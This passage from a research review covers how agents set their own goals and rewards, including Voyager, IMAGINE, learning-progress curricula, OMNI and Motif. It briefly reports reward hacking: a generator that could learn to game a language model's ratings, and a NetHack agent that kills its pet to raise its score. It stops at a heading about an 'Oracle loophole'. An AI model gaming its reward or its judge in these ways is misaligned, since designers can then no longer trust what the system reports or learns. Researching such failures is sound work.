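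### A response to the situation or a familiar progression?

There is a good case that GPT-4 responded to the agent's situation. It received a new description of the agent before every proposal, and the three runs produced different collections of items. Of the 105 different items collected across the runs, 30 appeared in every run and 52 in only one.

Items that appeared in only one run often match the terrain of that run. The first run was the only one to pass through a desert and a bamboo jungle, and the only one in which the agent collected cactus, bamboo, green dye and scaffolding. Green dye comes from smelting cactus, and scaffolding requires bamboo and string, so the agent can't have picked these up by accident. In the second run, the agent found amethyst and made a spyglass, and in the third it found gold and redstone and made a clock. A fixed list of tasks would be unlikely to produce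 items that match the terrain this closely.

The 30 shared items look much more like a familiar progression. They include wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, a furnace, a shield, an iron sword and a full set of iron armour. A Minecraft guide would recommend most of these to a beginner. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because the recipes require certain items and every miner collects dirt and gravel. The fifth rule in the prompt also calls for better equipment. But the recipes don't require an agent to make iron boots before a clock, so the game alone does not explain the whole pattern.

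GPT-4's responses to the landscape also depended on knowledge from text. A player who had never heard of green dye would have little reason to put a cactus in a furnace. The researchers say their wiki is optional because GPT-3.5 already understands the game well. Even the older model Codex knew many of the recipes. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), which used language-guided modelling of the game, reports that Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of all the items tested and 81% of common tools and their materials. When the quantities also had to be right, the figures fell to 55% and 69%.

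The two readings are compatible, because the agent's surroundings could determine which remembered knowledge GPT-4 used, much as an experienced player who finds a desert chooses among known options. It is harder to say what GPT-4 would propose in a world where that knowledge was missing or wrong.

### Changed recipes and unfamiliar names

Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, tested Voyager in a version of Minecraft with altered recipes. Their own agent, ADAM, learns the recipes by experiment. It receives letters in place of the names of its actions. It records which items each action uses up and produces, and a language model guesses which items the action requires. ADAM then removes one suspected item at a time and repeats the action. If the product never appears without that item, ADAM records the item as necessary.

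Both agents used the same version of GPT-4. Each had three runs of up to 200 steps at each level, where a step is one whole action or program. The table gives the average number of steps in successful runs, with the number of successes in brackets:

| Agent and recipes | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, normal | 8 (3) | 10 (3) | 27 (3) | 113 (2) |
| Voyager, altered | 95 (2) | 152 (2) | none | none |
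| ADAM, normal | 23 (3) | 33 (3) | 53 (3) | 68 (3) |
| ADAM, altered | 28 (3) | 52 (3) | 94 (3) | 109 (2) |

With normal recipes, Voyager made its first tools much faster than ADAM, probably because GPT-4 had already learned how to make them. With altered recipes, Voyager took about twelve times as long to make a wooden tool and never made an iron one, while ADAM slowed down far less. Even with only three runs per condition, this is strong evidence that Voyager's early speed depended on recalled knowledge.

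The test put Voyager at an unnecessary disadvantage. When Voyager fails to make something, the game normally returns a message listing the missing ingredients. Yu and Lu kept these messages but did not always update them to match the new recipes, so Voyager may have received incorrect lists in addition to relying on remembered recipes that no longer applied. ADAM also had an advantage while learning because it could begin an experiment with any items it had already discovered.

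The results also concern Voyager's ability to make things more than its choice of what to make. Yu and Lu tested another version with the target, such as a diamond, added to Voyager's curriculum. It did no better with altered recipes, making a wooden tool in two runs, a stone tool in one, and again no iron tools. If poor proposals had been the main problem, supplying the target should have helped. Yu and Lu report how many steps the agents took but not which tasks GPT-4 proposed, so it's unclear whether its proposals changed once the usual recipes stopped working.

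*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed the rules of Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. In the altered worlds, mining stone might yield diamonds, a table might require two diamonds, and cows might attack. One of the agents tested had a task proposer and a skill library adapted partly from Voyager. This agent and every other method compared performed worse in the altered worlds. Results improved with an added step in which GPT-4 inferred general rules from what had happened to the agent.

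Loss of prior knowledge cannot explain the whole decline. Two of the other methods used reinforcement learning and trained from scratch in each world, so they had no prior knowledge to lose, yet their performance also fell. Some of the altered worlds must have been harder. Tang and colleagues also gave the agents a list of achievements to unlock, so the experiment tested how well the agents adapted to new rules while pursuing goals from a fixed set.

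A third approach is to remove familiar names. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, divide the discovery of a useful tool or method into three stages, and express the chance of success as

S = C × R × E + G

C is the probability that the agent obtains what it needs, R the probability that it then recognises and takes the opportunity, E the probability that it then succeeds, and G the probability that it succeeds without the tool. They illustrate the first three terms with Voyager collecting rotten flesh. The agent has to see a zombie, recognise that killing it will provide rotten flesh, and kill it. GPT-4 learned in training that zombies drop rotten flesh, so Voyager has almost nothing left to learn for the second step, whereas a new player would have to discover this fact.

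Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested newer models, though not Voyager itself, in a game where random letters replaced all the object names. The models had to open nine to eleven locked doors. They could search for the keys one by one, or combine two of the objects they found into a machine that produced any key they needed. Larger models generally opened all the doors more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the difference came from the recognition stage.

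In a second test, models had to do long division and could call a set of unexplained tools, one of which gave the answer. The largest Qwen3.5 model tested found that tool only 2% of the time, mostly because it did the calculation itself. The figure rose to 60% when the model was told that one of the tools could solve the problem, so it was able to explore but rarely did so without a reason. These results suggest that exploration in Voyager depends on the prompt, which asks for novelty at every step. They don't imply that a newer model would stop exploring if given the same prompt.

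Replacing GPT-4 with models with less knowledge of Minecraft gives weaker evidence, because such models are usually weaker in other ways. *MindForge* (2024) reports that when Voyager ran on three small open-weight models, it struggled even to collect a single block of dirt or wood, which it did every time with GPT-4. One model, Mistral-7B, named the wrong kind of tool as necessary for digging dirt. Further training on Minecraft manuals and on records of GPT-4's reasoning and code did not help it. Knowledge of the game was evidently not enough for a model that couldn't use it to write working programs.

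Researchers could best separate the two readings by studying the proposals directly. They could give GPT-4 the same history of tasks with different surroundings, or rename every item, and record what it proposed before the agent acted. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar study of Codex in Crafter, which assessed whether its suggested goals were diverse, sensible and suited to the context. About 5% of the goals were impossible under the game's physics. However, Crafter's rules are close enough to Minecraft's that Codex could still have drawn on knowledge of Minecraft.

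### Successors

Later systems have changed how tasks are proposed. *VoyagerVision* (2025) keeps Voyager's general design but adds images, which give the agent a better way to check its success and let it attempt a wider range of goals, including building tasks. According to the paper, the original Voyager's prompt concentrated on collecting resources "from wooden to diamond", partly because GPT-4 could not see images.

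*EvoSkill* (2026) keeps the idea of a growing skill library, but instead of using a curriculum to generate new skills, it analyses an agent's failures and writes or revises skills to prevent them. Such an agent improves at the tasks it fails, so something else has to supply those tasks. Voyager's curriculum, by contrast, could lead it to learn fishing without anyone assigning that task.

*SimSkill* (2026) calls Voyager the seminal example of an agent that keeps acquiring skills through experience, and applies the approach to traffic simulation. It also describes newer methods that maintain skills. One, SkillOpt, accepts a change to a skill only if the change improves performance on held-out test tasks. This is a stricter check than Voyager's single verdict from a critic, but it requires test tasks and a performance measure before the agent begins.

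Skill libraries have spread beyond Minecraft. By early 2026, programs such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code used a common format in which each skill is a folder of instructions and optional scripts. According to *EvoSkill*, people still wrote most of these skills by hand.

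## Agents trained to set their own goals: IMAGINE and learning progress

Voyager does not get better at choosing tasks, because GPT-4's weights stay fixed and people wrote the rules in its prompt. An older line of research, with roots in robotics, makes goal-setting part of what an agent learns. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) traces it to work from 2004 in which an agent formed a new goal whenever it met a striking event. In later autotelic agents, training can change the agent's goals as well as its skills. Designers still supply a lot, usually including the rule for choosing between goals.

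### The autotelic loop

At the start of an episode, an autotelic agent observes the scene and samples a goal. It then acts, and an internal success check tests whether it has reached the goal and produces the reward. The agent uses the result to improve its skills. In the fuller versions Colas and colleagues describe in their survey, it also revises the success check and how it chooses goals, and uses both revisions in the next episode.

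An agent can also use failed attempts to learn about goals it was not pursuing. If it picks up a blue chair when trying to pick up a red cat, the check returns 0 for the cat, but the agent can store the episode as a successful example of picking up a blue chair. Most of the systems below depend on this technique, called hindsight relabelling.

### Learning progress

Autotelic agents often use learning progress to choose among their goals. Let Pₜ(g) be the probability that the agent succeeds at goal g after t episodes of training. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress as the improvement that k more episodes of practice on that goal would bring:

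LP(g) = Pₜ₊ₖ(g) − Pₜ(g)

The agent cannot measure its future success, so in practice it uses the recent past as a guide. Many systems also take the absolute value, so that a goal the agent is forgetting counts as much as one it is learning:

ALP(g) = |Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g)|

Take an agent with three goals. It has mastered picking up dirt, it is improving at making a stone pickaxe, and it cannot possibly make a pickaxe out of water. Suppose that it picks goals in proportion to ALP 80% of the time and at random the other 20%:

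| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | ALP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up dirt | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | about 7% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | about 87% |
| Make a pickaxe out of water | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 7% |

The agent spends nearly all its time on the stone pickaxe. Once its success rate on that goal stops rising, the ALP falls to 0 and the agent no longer favours the goal. If its success rate for dirt meanwhile drops to 0.70, the ALP for dirt becomes 0.28 and the agent goes back to practising it. The random picks are necessary because a goal the agent can't yet achieve, such as an iron pickaxe, may become learnable once it can make a stone one.

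A fourth goal might be to win a coin toss. The agent succeeds half the time however much it practises, so its true learning progress is 0. A rule that favours goals of middling difficulty would keep selecting the coin toss forever. Rewarding novelty has a similar weakness. An agent rewarded for seeing new images may never leave a television showing static, because the image is always changing. Learning progress avoids both problems because it depends on whether practice changes the result.

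However, this protection depends on measuring success rates accurately. If the agent compares two batches of 20 tosses, chance alone will make their success rates differ by about 0.13 on average, which is half the ALP of the stone pickaxe. With batches of 2,000 tosses, the average difference falls to about 0.013. An agent with thousands of goals can't attempt each one thousands of times, so a lot of the later research is about estimating learning progress from limited experience.

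According to the survey by Colas and colleagues, from the 1990s researchers used learning progress to reward an agent for improving its predictions, and from 2007 some proposed using it to reward growing competence at goals. Either way, learning progress ranks goals the agent already has and does not produce new ones.

### IMAGINE: new goals from old words

IMAGINE produces new goals by recombining words. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) places the agent, a simulated hand, in a flat world called Playground. Each scene holds three red, blue or green objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. The hand can go to a part of the scene, grasp an object, or make an animal or plant grow. Animals grow when the hand brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water.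 A small grammar describes 256 achievable goals, such as "go bottom left" and "grow green animal".

A program plays the part of a caregiver. When the agent chooses a goal, the program puts the necessary objects in the scene and adds others at random. When the episode ends, it describes what the agent has achieved, for example "you grasp red door". The agent removes the "you" and keeps the rest as a goal for later. The program never mentions 64 of the 256 goals, which the researchers held back for testing.

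The agent learns its success check, a neural network that predicts whether a sentence matches a scene, from the same descriptions. Sentences the partner used about a scene are positive examples for that scene, and all other sentences the agent knows are negative examples. The method therefore assumes that the partner mentions every sentence the agent knows that is true of the scene.

To invent a goal, the agent looks for two known sentences that differ by one word and treats the two differing words as interchangeable. For example, if it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can swap "grasp" for "grow" and turn another known sentence, "grasp green tree", into "grow green tree", which the partner has never said. Once the researchers switch this mechanism on, the agent takes half its goals from the partner's descriptions and half from its own inventions.

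Given all the partner's sentences, the mechanism produces 136 new ones, 56 of which are among the held-back goals. Most of the others are either impossible in Playground, such as "grow red lamp", or ungrammatical, such as "go bottom top".

In new scenes, the agent succeeded about 95% of the time on goals that the partner had described. On the held-back goals, it succeeded 76% of the time with imagination and 51% without it, averaged over ten runs. Inventing goals therefore made it better at carrying out instructions it had never received.

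The most interesting case is growing plants, which the partner never describes, although it does describe growing animals. Before the agent started to imagine goals, it brought plants food and water equally often, as it did with animals. Its success check had already generalised better than its behaviour and gave a reward only when the agent brought water. After the agent began setting itself goals such as "grow green tree", this check gradually led it to bring water more often, without any reward from outside. The partner did help, though, by putting water in the scene whenever the agent chose to grow a plant, while food could appear only as a random extra.

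The agent also carried food and water to furniture, which never grows. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll. The behaviour is reasonable for an agent that has seen animals grow and doesn't know that lamps can't. The agent never imagined growing or grasping a flower, because the partner had never used the word "flower" and substitution cannot introduce a new word.

Control experiments help explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced the imagined goals with random strings of words, the agent explored more but did no better on the held-back goals. When they removed half of the imagined goals, it still improved, including on similar goals it had not imagined. The improvement also depended on the network's design, which processes each object separately with shared weights, so that what it learns about one object carries over to others. When the network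 instead took in the whole scene at once, the success rate was 15% with imagination and 17% without.

The designers thus supplied the division of the world into objects, the grammar, and the rule for swapping words. They also wrote the partner. It gives no instructions, but Sigaud and colleagues point out that it guides which goals the agent learns to represent by describing some interactions and not others. The agent can eventually do without much of this guidance. When the partner spoke only during the first tenth of training, the agent with imagination did better on the held-back goals than an agent without imagination whose partner was always present.

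IMAGINE chooses among its goals at random, so it keeps attempting impossible ones, such as growing lamps. A version that imagined half as many goals explored the held-back interactions more than the full version did, probably because it practised each goal more. Colas and colleagues take this as a reason to choose goals by learning progress in future.

### A Minecraft curriculum based on learning progress

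In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used learning progress on a large scale, but with goals from a fixed list. Their agent played "Simon Says" in Minecraft. The system assigned one of 107 items, from dirt to diamond tools, and the agent earned a reward of 1 if it obtained the item within five minutes. The system then assigned another.

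Some Minecraft tasks depend on chance, as the coin toss does. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of games, even a perfect agent succeeds in only 20% of them.

The researchers also worked out how far apart two measurements should be. If each success rate is the average of n attempts, and the measurements are a time Δt apart, the expected squared error in the estimated rate of progress is approximately

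2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

Here σ² is the variance of a single attempt and μ″ is the curvature of the true success rate over time. The first term is the effect of luck, which shrinks as the gap widens, and the second is the error from treating a curve as a straight line, which grows. The best gap is therefore intermediate, and it can be shorter when there are more attempts.

In practice, the system used two running averages instead of two snapshots. The fast average, p_fast, follows recent results closely. The slow one, p_slow, is a running average of the fast one and lags behind it. Learning progress is the gap between them after an adjustment:

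LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as about 0.19, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as about 0.02. Kanitscheider and colleagues chose it because they wanted the agent to learn many tasks a little rather than a few very well. The system then picked from roughly the top fifth of tasks about 90% of the time.

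They also tested an exploration bonus, a small reward for obtaining any item on the list, whichever one the system had named. An item counted as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts:

| Method | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Random choice of items, no bonus | 17 |
| Random choice, bonus for every item | 43 |
| Random choice, bonus only for items not yet learned reliably | about 70 |
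| Choice by improvement only, with the same bonus | 79 |
| Choice by improvement or decline, with the same bonus | 82 |

When the curriculum counted only improvement, the agent went through cycles of forgetting. If it got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum set saplings as the goal more often, which kept the agent above ground and improved its results with other surface items. Meanwhile, the agent forgot how to mine, and the curriculum did not respond until the agent's mining began to improve again. Counting declines as well broke the cycle, because the curriculum then set underground items as goals as soon as the agent started to fail at them.

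Most of the gain, from 17 items to about 70, came before learning progress was added, and the team tested learning progress only together with the bonus. They ran each method only once because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. The researchers found little variation between runs, but a difference of three items is still weak evidence. The gain from 70 to 82 is more convincing, especially because the extra items included gold and diamond ones.

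In this system, people wrote the item list, the success check and the formula, including its preference for breadth. The agent receives the name of an item and has no part in choosing it. Under the survey's broad definition, the agent is autotelic if one counts the curriculum as part of it. Agent57 raises the same question about what belongs to the agent.

### Agents in worlds made of text

Language can express much more than a fixed item list, so other researchers moved to text worlds, where the agent reads descriptions and types commands. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) that such worlds make it easier to connect a goal to an observation, since both are sentences. Language also makes it easy to state impossible goals, which the agent has to learn to avoid.

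*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent in a simulated kitchen in the text game ScienceWorld and found that feedback from a simulated partner mattered even more than the agent's goals. Each goal is a short description, such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it when those exact words appear in the description of the room. The hardest goals require the agent to fetch water and then freeze or boil it. After each episode, the partner names any of 14 chosen goals that the agent has achieved.

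With this partner, the basic agent scored 72 on average. Without feedback it scored 4, because it hardly ever reached a goal by chance. Too many goals can also keep an agent from learning the useful ones. When the partner named everything the agent had achieved, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, such as containers inside other containers, and scored 0 on the 14 that counted, although the researchers stopped its training halfway through the usual time.

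The best agent scored 87. It preferred goals at which it succeeded about half the time, pursued several in a row, and explored at random after finishing one. An agent that explored the same way but chose its goals at random scored 78, so the choice of goals probably doesn't account for all of the difference between 72 and 87. Scores also varied a good deal from run to run.

In another test, the researchers assigned goals at random and added 100 nonsensical ones, each asking for a substance with a made-up name. The agent scored 68, not significantly below the basic agent. An impossible goal can still lead an agent to do something new, and the partner can then point out what it achieved. This fits with IMAGINE, where random strings of words increased exploration but not success on new instructions.

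The ScienceWorld agent could choose only goals that it had already achieved. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction in an agent called LMA3 by expanding the partner's job and giving it to ChatGPT. After each episode in a text-based kitchen, ChatGPT lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved. After 4,000 episodes, it also starts to propose goals that combine two to four steps the agent already knows. ChatGPT also judges whether the agent has achieved its goals. In 10,000 episodes, the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, including "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer".

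This variety came more from a small change in the prompt than from the goal generator. When the researchers replaced 11 simple examples of goals with 11 more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time, the number of different goals increased greatly. Adding the goal generator had only a slight effect, and nearly all its complex goals were recipes, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the limited range of things to do in a kitchen. The system needs no hand-written goals or rewards, as they say, but their examples influenced what ChatGPT picked out. The agent's skills were also simple. It memorised a sequence of actions for each goal, which worked because the kitchen was identical in every episode.

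### MAGELLAN: predicting one's own progress

ChatGPT did not track how well the LMA3 agent was learning. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent kept giving itself trivial programs to write. They argue that pretrained language models are not designed to pick tasks of suitable difficulty but could be trained to do so. In MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model to do one part of this, predicting how likely it is to succeed at a goal.

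Their text world, Little-Zoo, combines instructions with sets of available objects. To grow a lion, for example, the agent needs water to grow a plant, the plant to grow a herbivore, and the herbivore to feed the lion. If the scene has no water, the task is impossible, but the instruction is the same. The researchers used 25,000 of the about 20 million combinations for training. In this set, 80% of the goals are impossible, 16% involve picking something up, and only 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involve growing a carnivore.

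With 500,000 episodes of training and random selection, each goal would get about 20 attempts, too few to measure progress on each one separately. One solution is to measure progress over groups of similar goals, but experts then have to define the groups in advance. MAGELLAN instead uses the language model's sense of which goals are alike. The model reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. After each batch of episodes, training adjusts these predictions to match the results, and an update for one goal also shifts the predictions for goals with similar meanings. The system keeps older copies of the predictor and calculates

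ALP(g) = |Cₙₑw(g) − Cₒₗd(g)|

where C is the predicted chance of success according to the new and old copies. The agent then picks goals in proportion to this estimate. At first it picks entirely at random, and the random share gradually falls to 20%.

Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category of possible goals. A method with expert groups learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in a single group, which the agent could easily avoid. On goals it had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for a method that counted results for each goal separately. Its error was much higher for carnivores, at 0.30.

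The researchers also replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was learning to grow carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, so the agent kept practising them and did about as well as it did with the expert groups. If the agent had stopped making progress on anything, the expert groups helped it find new learnable goals sooner than MAGELLAN did.

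MAGELLAN gives an agent a learned estimate of its own abilities, which neither IMAGINE nor the Minecraft agent had. But the researchers supplied the 25,000 goals and the test for success, and they decided that the agent should prefer goals on which its ability is changing. The agent cannot decide that growing lions is pointless and do something else. It also cannot use learning progress to distinguish a worthwhile skill from a trivial one that it happens to be improving at. Other researchers had already built a system called OMNI in response to this criticism. The experiments used one small model in one artificial world, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

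### How to score an agent that sets its own goals

When designers set an agent's goals, they can score it by how often it reaches them, but an agent that invents its own goals may become good at things nobody thought to test. In their survey, Colas and colleagues suggest several indirect measures, such as how much of the world the agent visits, how well it does on held-back goals, and how quickly it learns a new task afterwards. Ideally, they would have people interact with each trained agent to find what it does best. They accept that this would be subjective, since people would also have to judge whether the agent's behaviour is interesting.

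The IMAGINE study combined held-back goals with a count of "interesting" interactions, those a person might take to be deliberate. Bringing water to a lamp counts, even though nothing grows. The count therefore includes sensible experiments that fail, but the researchers still had to list the interactions in advance.

Colas and colleagues concede that there is "no objective evaluation set" for LMA3, so they wrote 69 test goals themselves, such as slicing a potato. The agent's stored action sequences achieved about 98% of them, although ChatGPT did not always detect this. An agent trained on exactly those 69 goals did slightly better, scoring 100%, but it learned nothing outside the list, while LMA3 collected thousands of other goals.

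The researchers therefore measured variety too, with a formula that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. They treated the first word of each goal, usually a verb, as its species:

D_q = (Σ p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_s is the share of goals that start with word s. With q = 0, the formula counts the different words. As q approaches 1, it gives less weight to rare ones. Suppose 97 of an agent's 100 goals start with "slice" and the other three start with "cook", "open" and "hide". With q = 0 the result is 4, the same as if each word began 25 goals, but as q approaches 1 the result falls to about 1.2. The lower value reveals the kind of repetition in Compton's bowls of oatmeal. The formula can also mislead, since it counts "grab" and "pick up" as different species.

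An agent that judges its own success can also be wrong. When people checked 100 of LMA3's episodes, they found that ChatGPT had counted about 9% of failures as successes and about 9% of successes as failures. At that rate, an agent that failed at everything would appear to succeed about 9% of the time.

These measures assess what an agent has learned or how varied its goals are, but not whether it chose them well. One way to assess that is to give the agent a standard. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) assigns an agent a ranking of values, infers a ranking of its preferences from its actions, and checks whether the two agree. This produces a clear score, but only because the designers have specified what the agent should care about.

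*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) instead compared language models with people. On each trial, both could choose which potion to learn to make. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose simple two-ingredient potions more often than people did. Most models also repeated their previous choice more often and chose fewer different potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to people in its preference for simple potions, but its choices were also less varied than theirs. Stronger models have since replaced most of these, so the size of the differences may have changed.

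Most of the models also favoured whichever potion came first on the menu, which is a flaw by any standard because the order has nothing to do with learning. Choosing easy potions would be a mistake for an agent that is supposed to master the whole menu, but it could be sensible for one that needs a few reliable recipes. The comparison with people does not show which of these the agent should be.

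## Language models that set tasks or rewards for a learning agent: OMNI, Motif and SIMA 2

An agent that chooses goals by learning progress will practise anything at which it is improving, including skills that nobody wants. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that could keep rearranging silverware forever, because each slightly new pattern is learnable. Agents had usually found trivial ways to satisfy earlier formulas for novelty or diversity, so instead of writing a formula for "interesting", Zhang and colleagues asked a language model which tasks were interesting. Its training text includes much that people have written about what they find interesting or boring.

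OMNI uses a language model to select tasks, Motif uses one to create a reward, and SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini models for both. In all three systems, another neural network trains on the tasks or rewards, so the language model's preferences affect what that network learns to do. In Voyager, by contrast, GPT-4 proposed tasks but no network learned from the results.

### OMNI: asking which tasks are interesting

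OMNI starts with learning progress, calculated much as in Kanitscheider and colleagues' Minecraft curriculum. One addition allows for tasks that a player can complete by accident. If the agent's success rate is p and that of a player acting at random is p₀, OMNI uses

(p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, where random play succeeds 20% of the time, therefore gets 0.5.

OMNI then uses the language model to help sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones. It labels the task at which the agent succeeds most often as interesting, then prompts the model to identify which other tasks are boring by comparison. It repeats this with the unlabelled task that has the highest success rate until every task has a label. If the agent is best at collecting wood, for example, the model may label collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood as boring.

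OMNI multiplies the chance of choosing a boring task by 0.001. Suppose an agent is improving equally fast at making a stone pickaxe and at nine variants of collecting wood. If the language model labels only the wood tasks boring, the pickaxe gets about 99% of the practice, rather than the 10% it would get from learning progress alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, the two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, after removing the need to eat and fight. They treated 15 tasks as interesting, then added 90 numerical repeats as boring tasks and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of task, each a series of up to five instructions such as picking something up or opening a door. The third took place in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR. These are the median numbers of tasks learned over ten runs:

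| Test | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time in the first two worlds, or 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned more tasks even when the total included the boring ones. This may be because harder tasks often require several pieces of the same material, so an agent that learns to make tools also gets practice at collecting materials.

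The Crafter and BabyAI results are weaker evidence of the language models' own judgement than they seem. The Crafter prompt gave GPT-3 three worked examples, one of which labelled collecting two or three pieces of wood as boring for an agent that could already collect wood. The BabyAI prompt gave GPT-4 similar examples and explained that recombinations of known tasks are not interesting. Both models were applying the researchers' distinction to new tasks. The examples in the prompts make it less surprising that OMNI did almost as well as a version with an idealised labeller.

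The number of possible tasks in the kitchen is infinite, so GPT-4 had to propose them. Its prompt contained no examples. GPT-4 received lists of what the agent could and could not do, suggested three tasks at a time, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed each one. In one case, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, finding the coffee machine and, more ambitiously, slicing the potato with the knife.

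OMNI's lead in the kitchen may not come entirely from choosing interesting tasks. The other two methods used randomly generated tasks with up to ten steps, and most of those were too hard. A language model asked only for easy tasks might have done about as well as OMNI. The researchers also tested each agent only on tasks that its own method had produced, so the totals come from different lists of tasks.

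Zhang and colleagues expect that a language model's judgement would also become unreliable if another system were trained to get high ratings from it. A task generator rewarded for those ratings could learn to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting but that don't interest people. They suggest correcting the model from time to time with human ratings.

### OMNI-EPIC: new worlds written as code

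OMNI chose tasks in worlds that people had built, while *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had language models write the worlds as well. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and prompts a language model for a new task that builds on them.

Another call to a language model turns the description into a Python program for a physics simulator. If the task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, the program puts the robot at one end, moves the segments, rewards progress, and ends the attempt if the robot falls off. If the program produces errors, the model has up to five rounds to fix them. Because the program includes the reward, one world can be used for opposite goals. With the same ball and moving target, a robot could earn reward for hitting the target or lose reward for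 touching it.

Before training begins, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards the task if the model rates it uninteresting. Faldor and colleagues liken this to researchers searching the literature to check whether an idea is new. They added this check because the archive can grow too large for the task generator to read at once, and because judging an idea is often easier for a model than producing a good one. The filter can catch repetition but is less likely to catch a bias it shares with the generator, such as a preference for tasks that sound impressive.

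DreamerV3, the algorithm that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, then trains a simulated R2D2 robot on the task. Each task has its own specialist agent, and an automatic success detector decides whether that agent has learned it. The agents' successes and failures influence later proposals, but language models write the world, the goal and the reward. Python could in principle describe any computable environment, but in this first version the researchers limited the system to one simulator and chose the robot and its six possible actions.

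### Motif: a reward built from preferences

OMNI's language model chooses what to practise in Crafter, but the game still supplies the reward. *Motif* describes a way to get a reward from a language model without the model playing or watching the game. NetHack shows a short message, such as "The door opens.", on about 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected these messages from an agent training to maximise the game's score. They gave 500,000 pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which could choose the message that suggested better play, or neither.

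A small neural network learned to give each message m a number r(m) that would reproduce these choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If descending the stairs had a value of 2 and bumping into solid stone a value of 0, the formula would predict that Llama 2 prefers the stairs about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the values until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A separate player then learns NetHack by reinforcement learning, with these values as its reward and no further input from Llama 2.

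Before using the values, the researchers set those below the median to zero, because small differences were unreliable, and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game. A message was therefore worth an eighth as much the second time and a twenty-seventh as much the third time. Without this division, the player went into endless loops. Llama 2 favoured interacting with armour and weapons, but the player could not use them with its limited set of actions.

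Motif gave some of its highest rewards to messages about opening doors, moving boulders, descending stairs and killing monsters. Opening a door achieves little in itself but often leads to something new. Motif rewards the agent as soon as it opens the door, whereas a novelty reward would come only when it reached the new place. The earlier reward makes it easier for the agent to learn to open doors.

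A player trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and a player trained on both scored higher still. The researchers call the first result surprising. However, their standard prompt told Llama 2 to prefer players that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Llama 2 therefore turned the designers' objective into more helpful intermediate rewards rather than choosing a different objective.

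The two rewards also produced different styles of play. The player trained on the score hurried down the dungeon before it was strong enough for the monsters there. Motif's player lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The player trained on the score killed its own pet in 99% of games. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the player more points. Motif's player killed its pet in about a third of games, though this varied widely between runs.

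### The Oracle loophole

In the standard NetHack task of finding the Oracle, a character several levels down, the environment gives a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing along the way. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human games. According to the original Motif paper, an agent trained on both this reward and Motif's reward succeeded in about 30% of attempts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, gives a figure of 40%.

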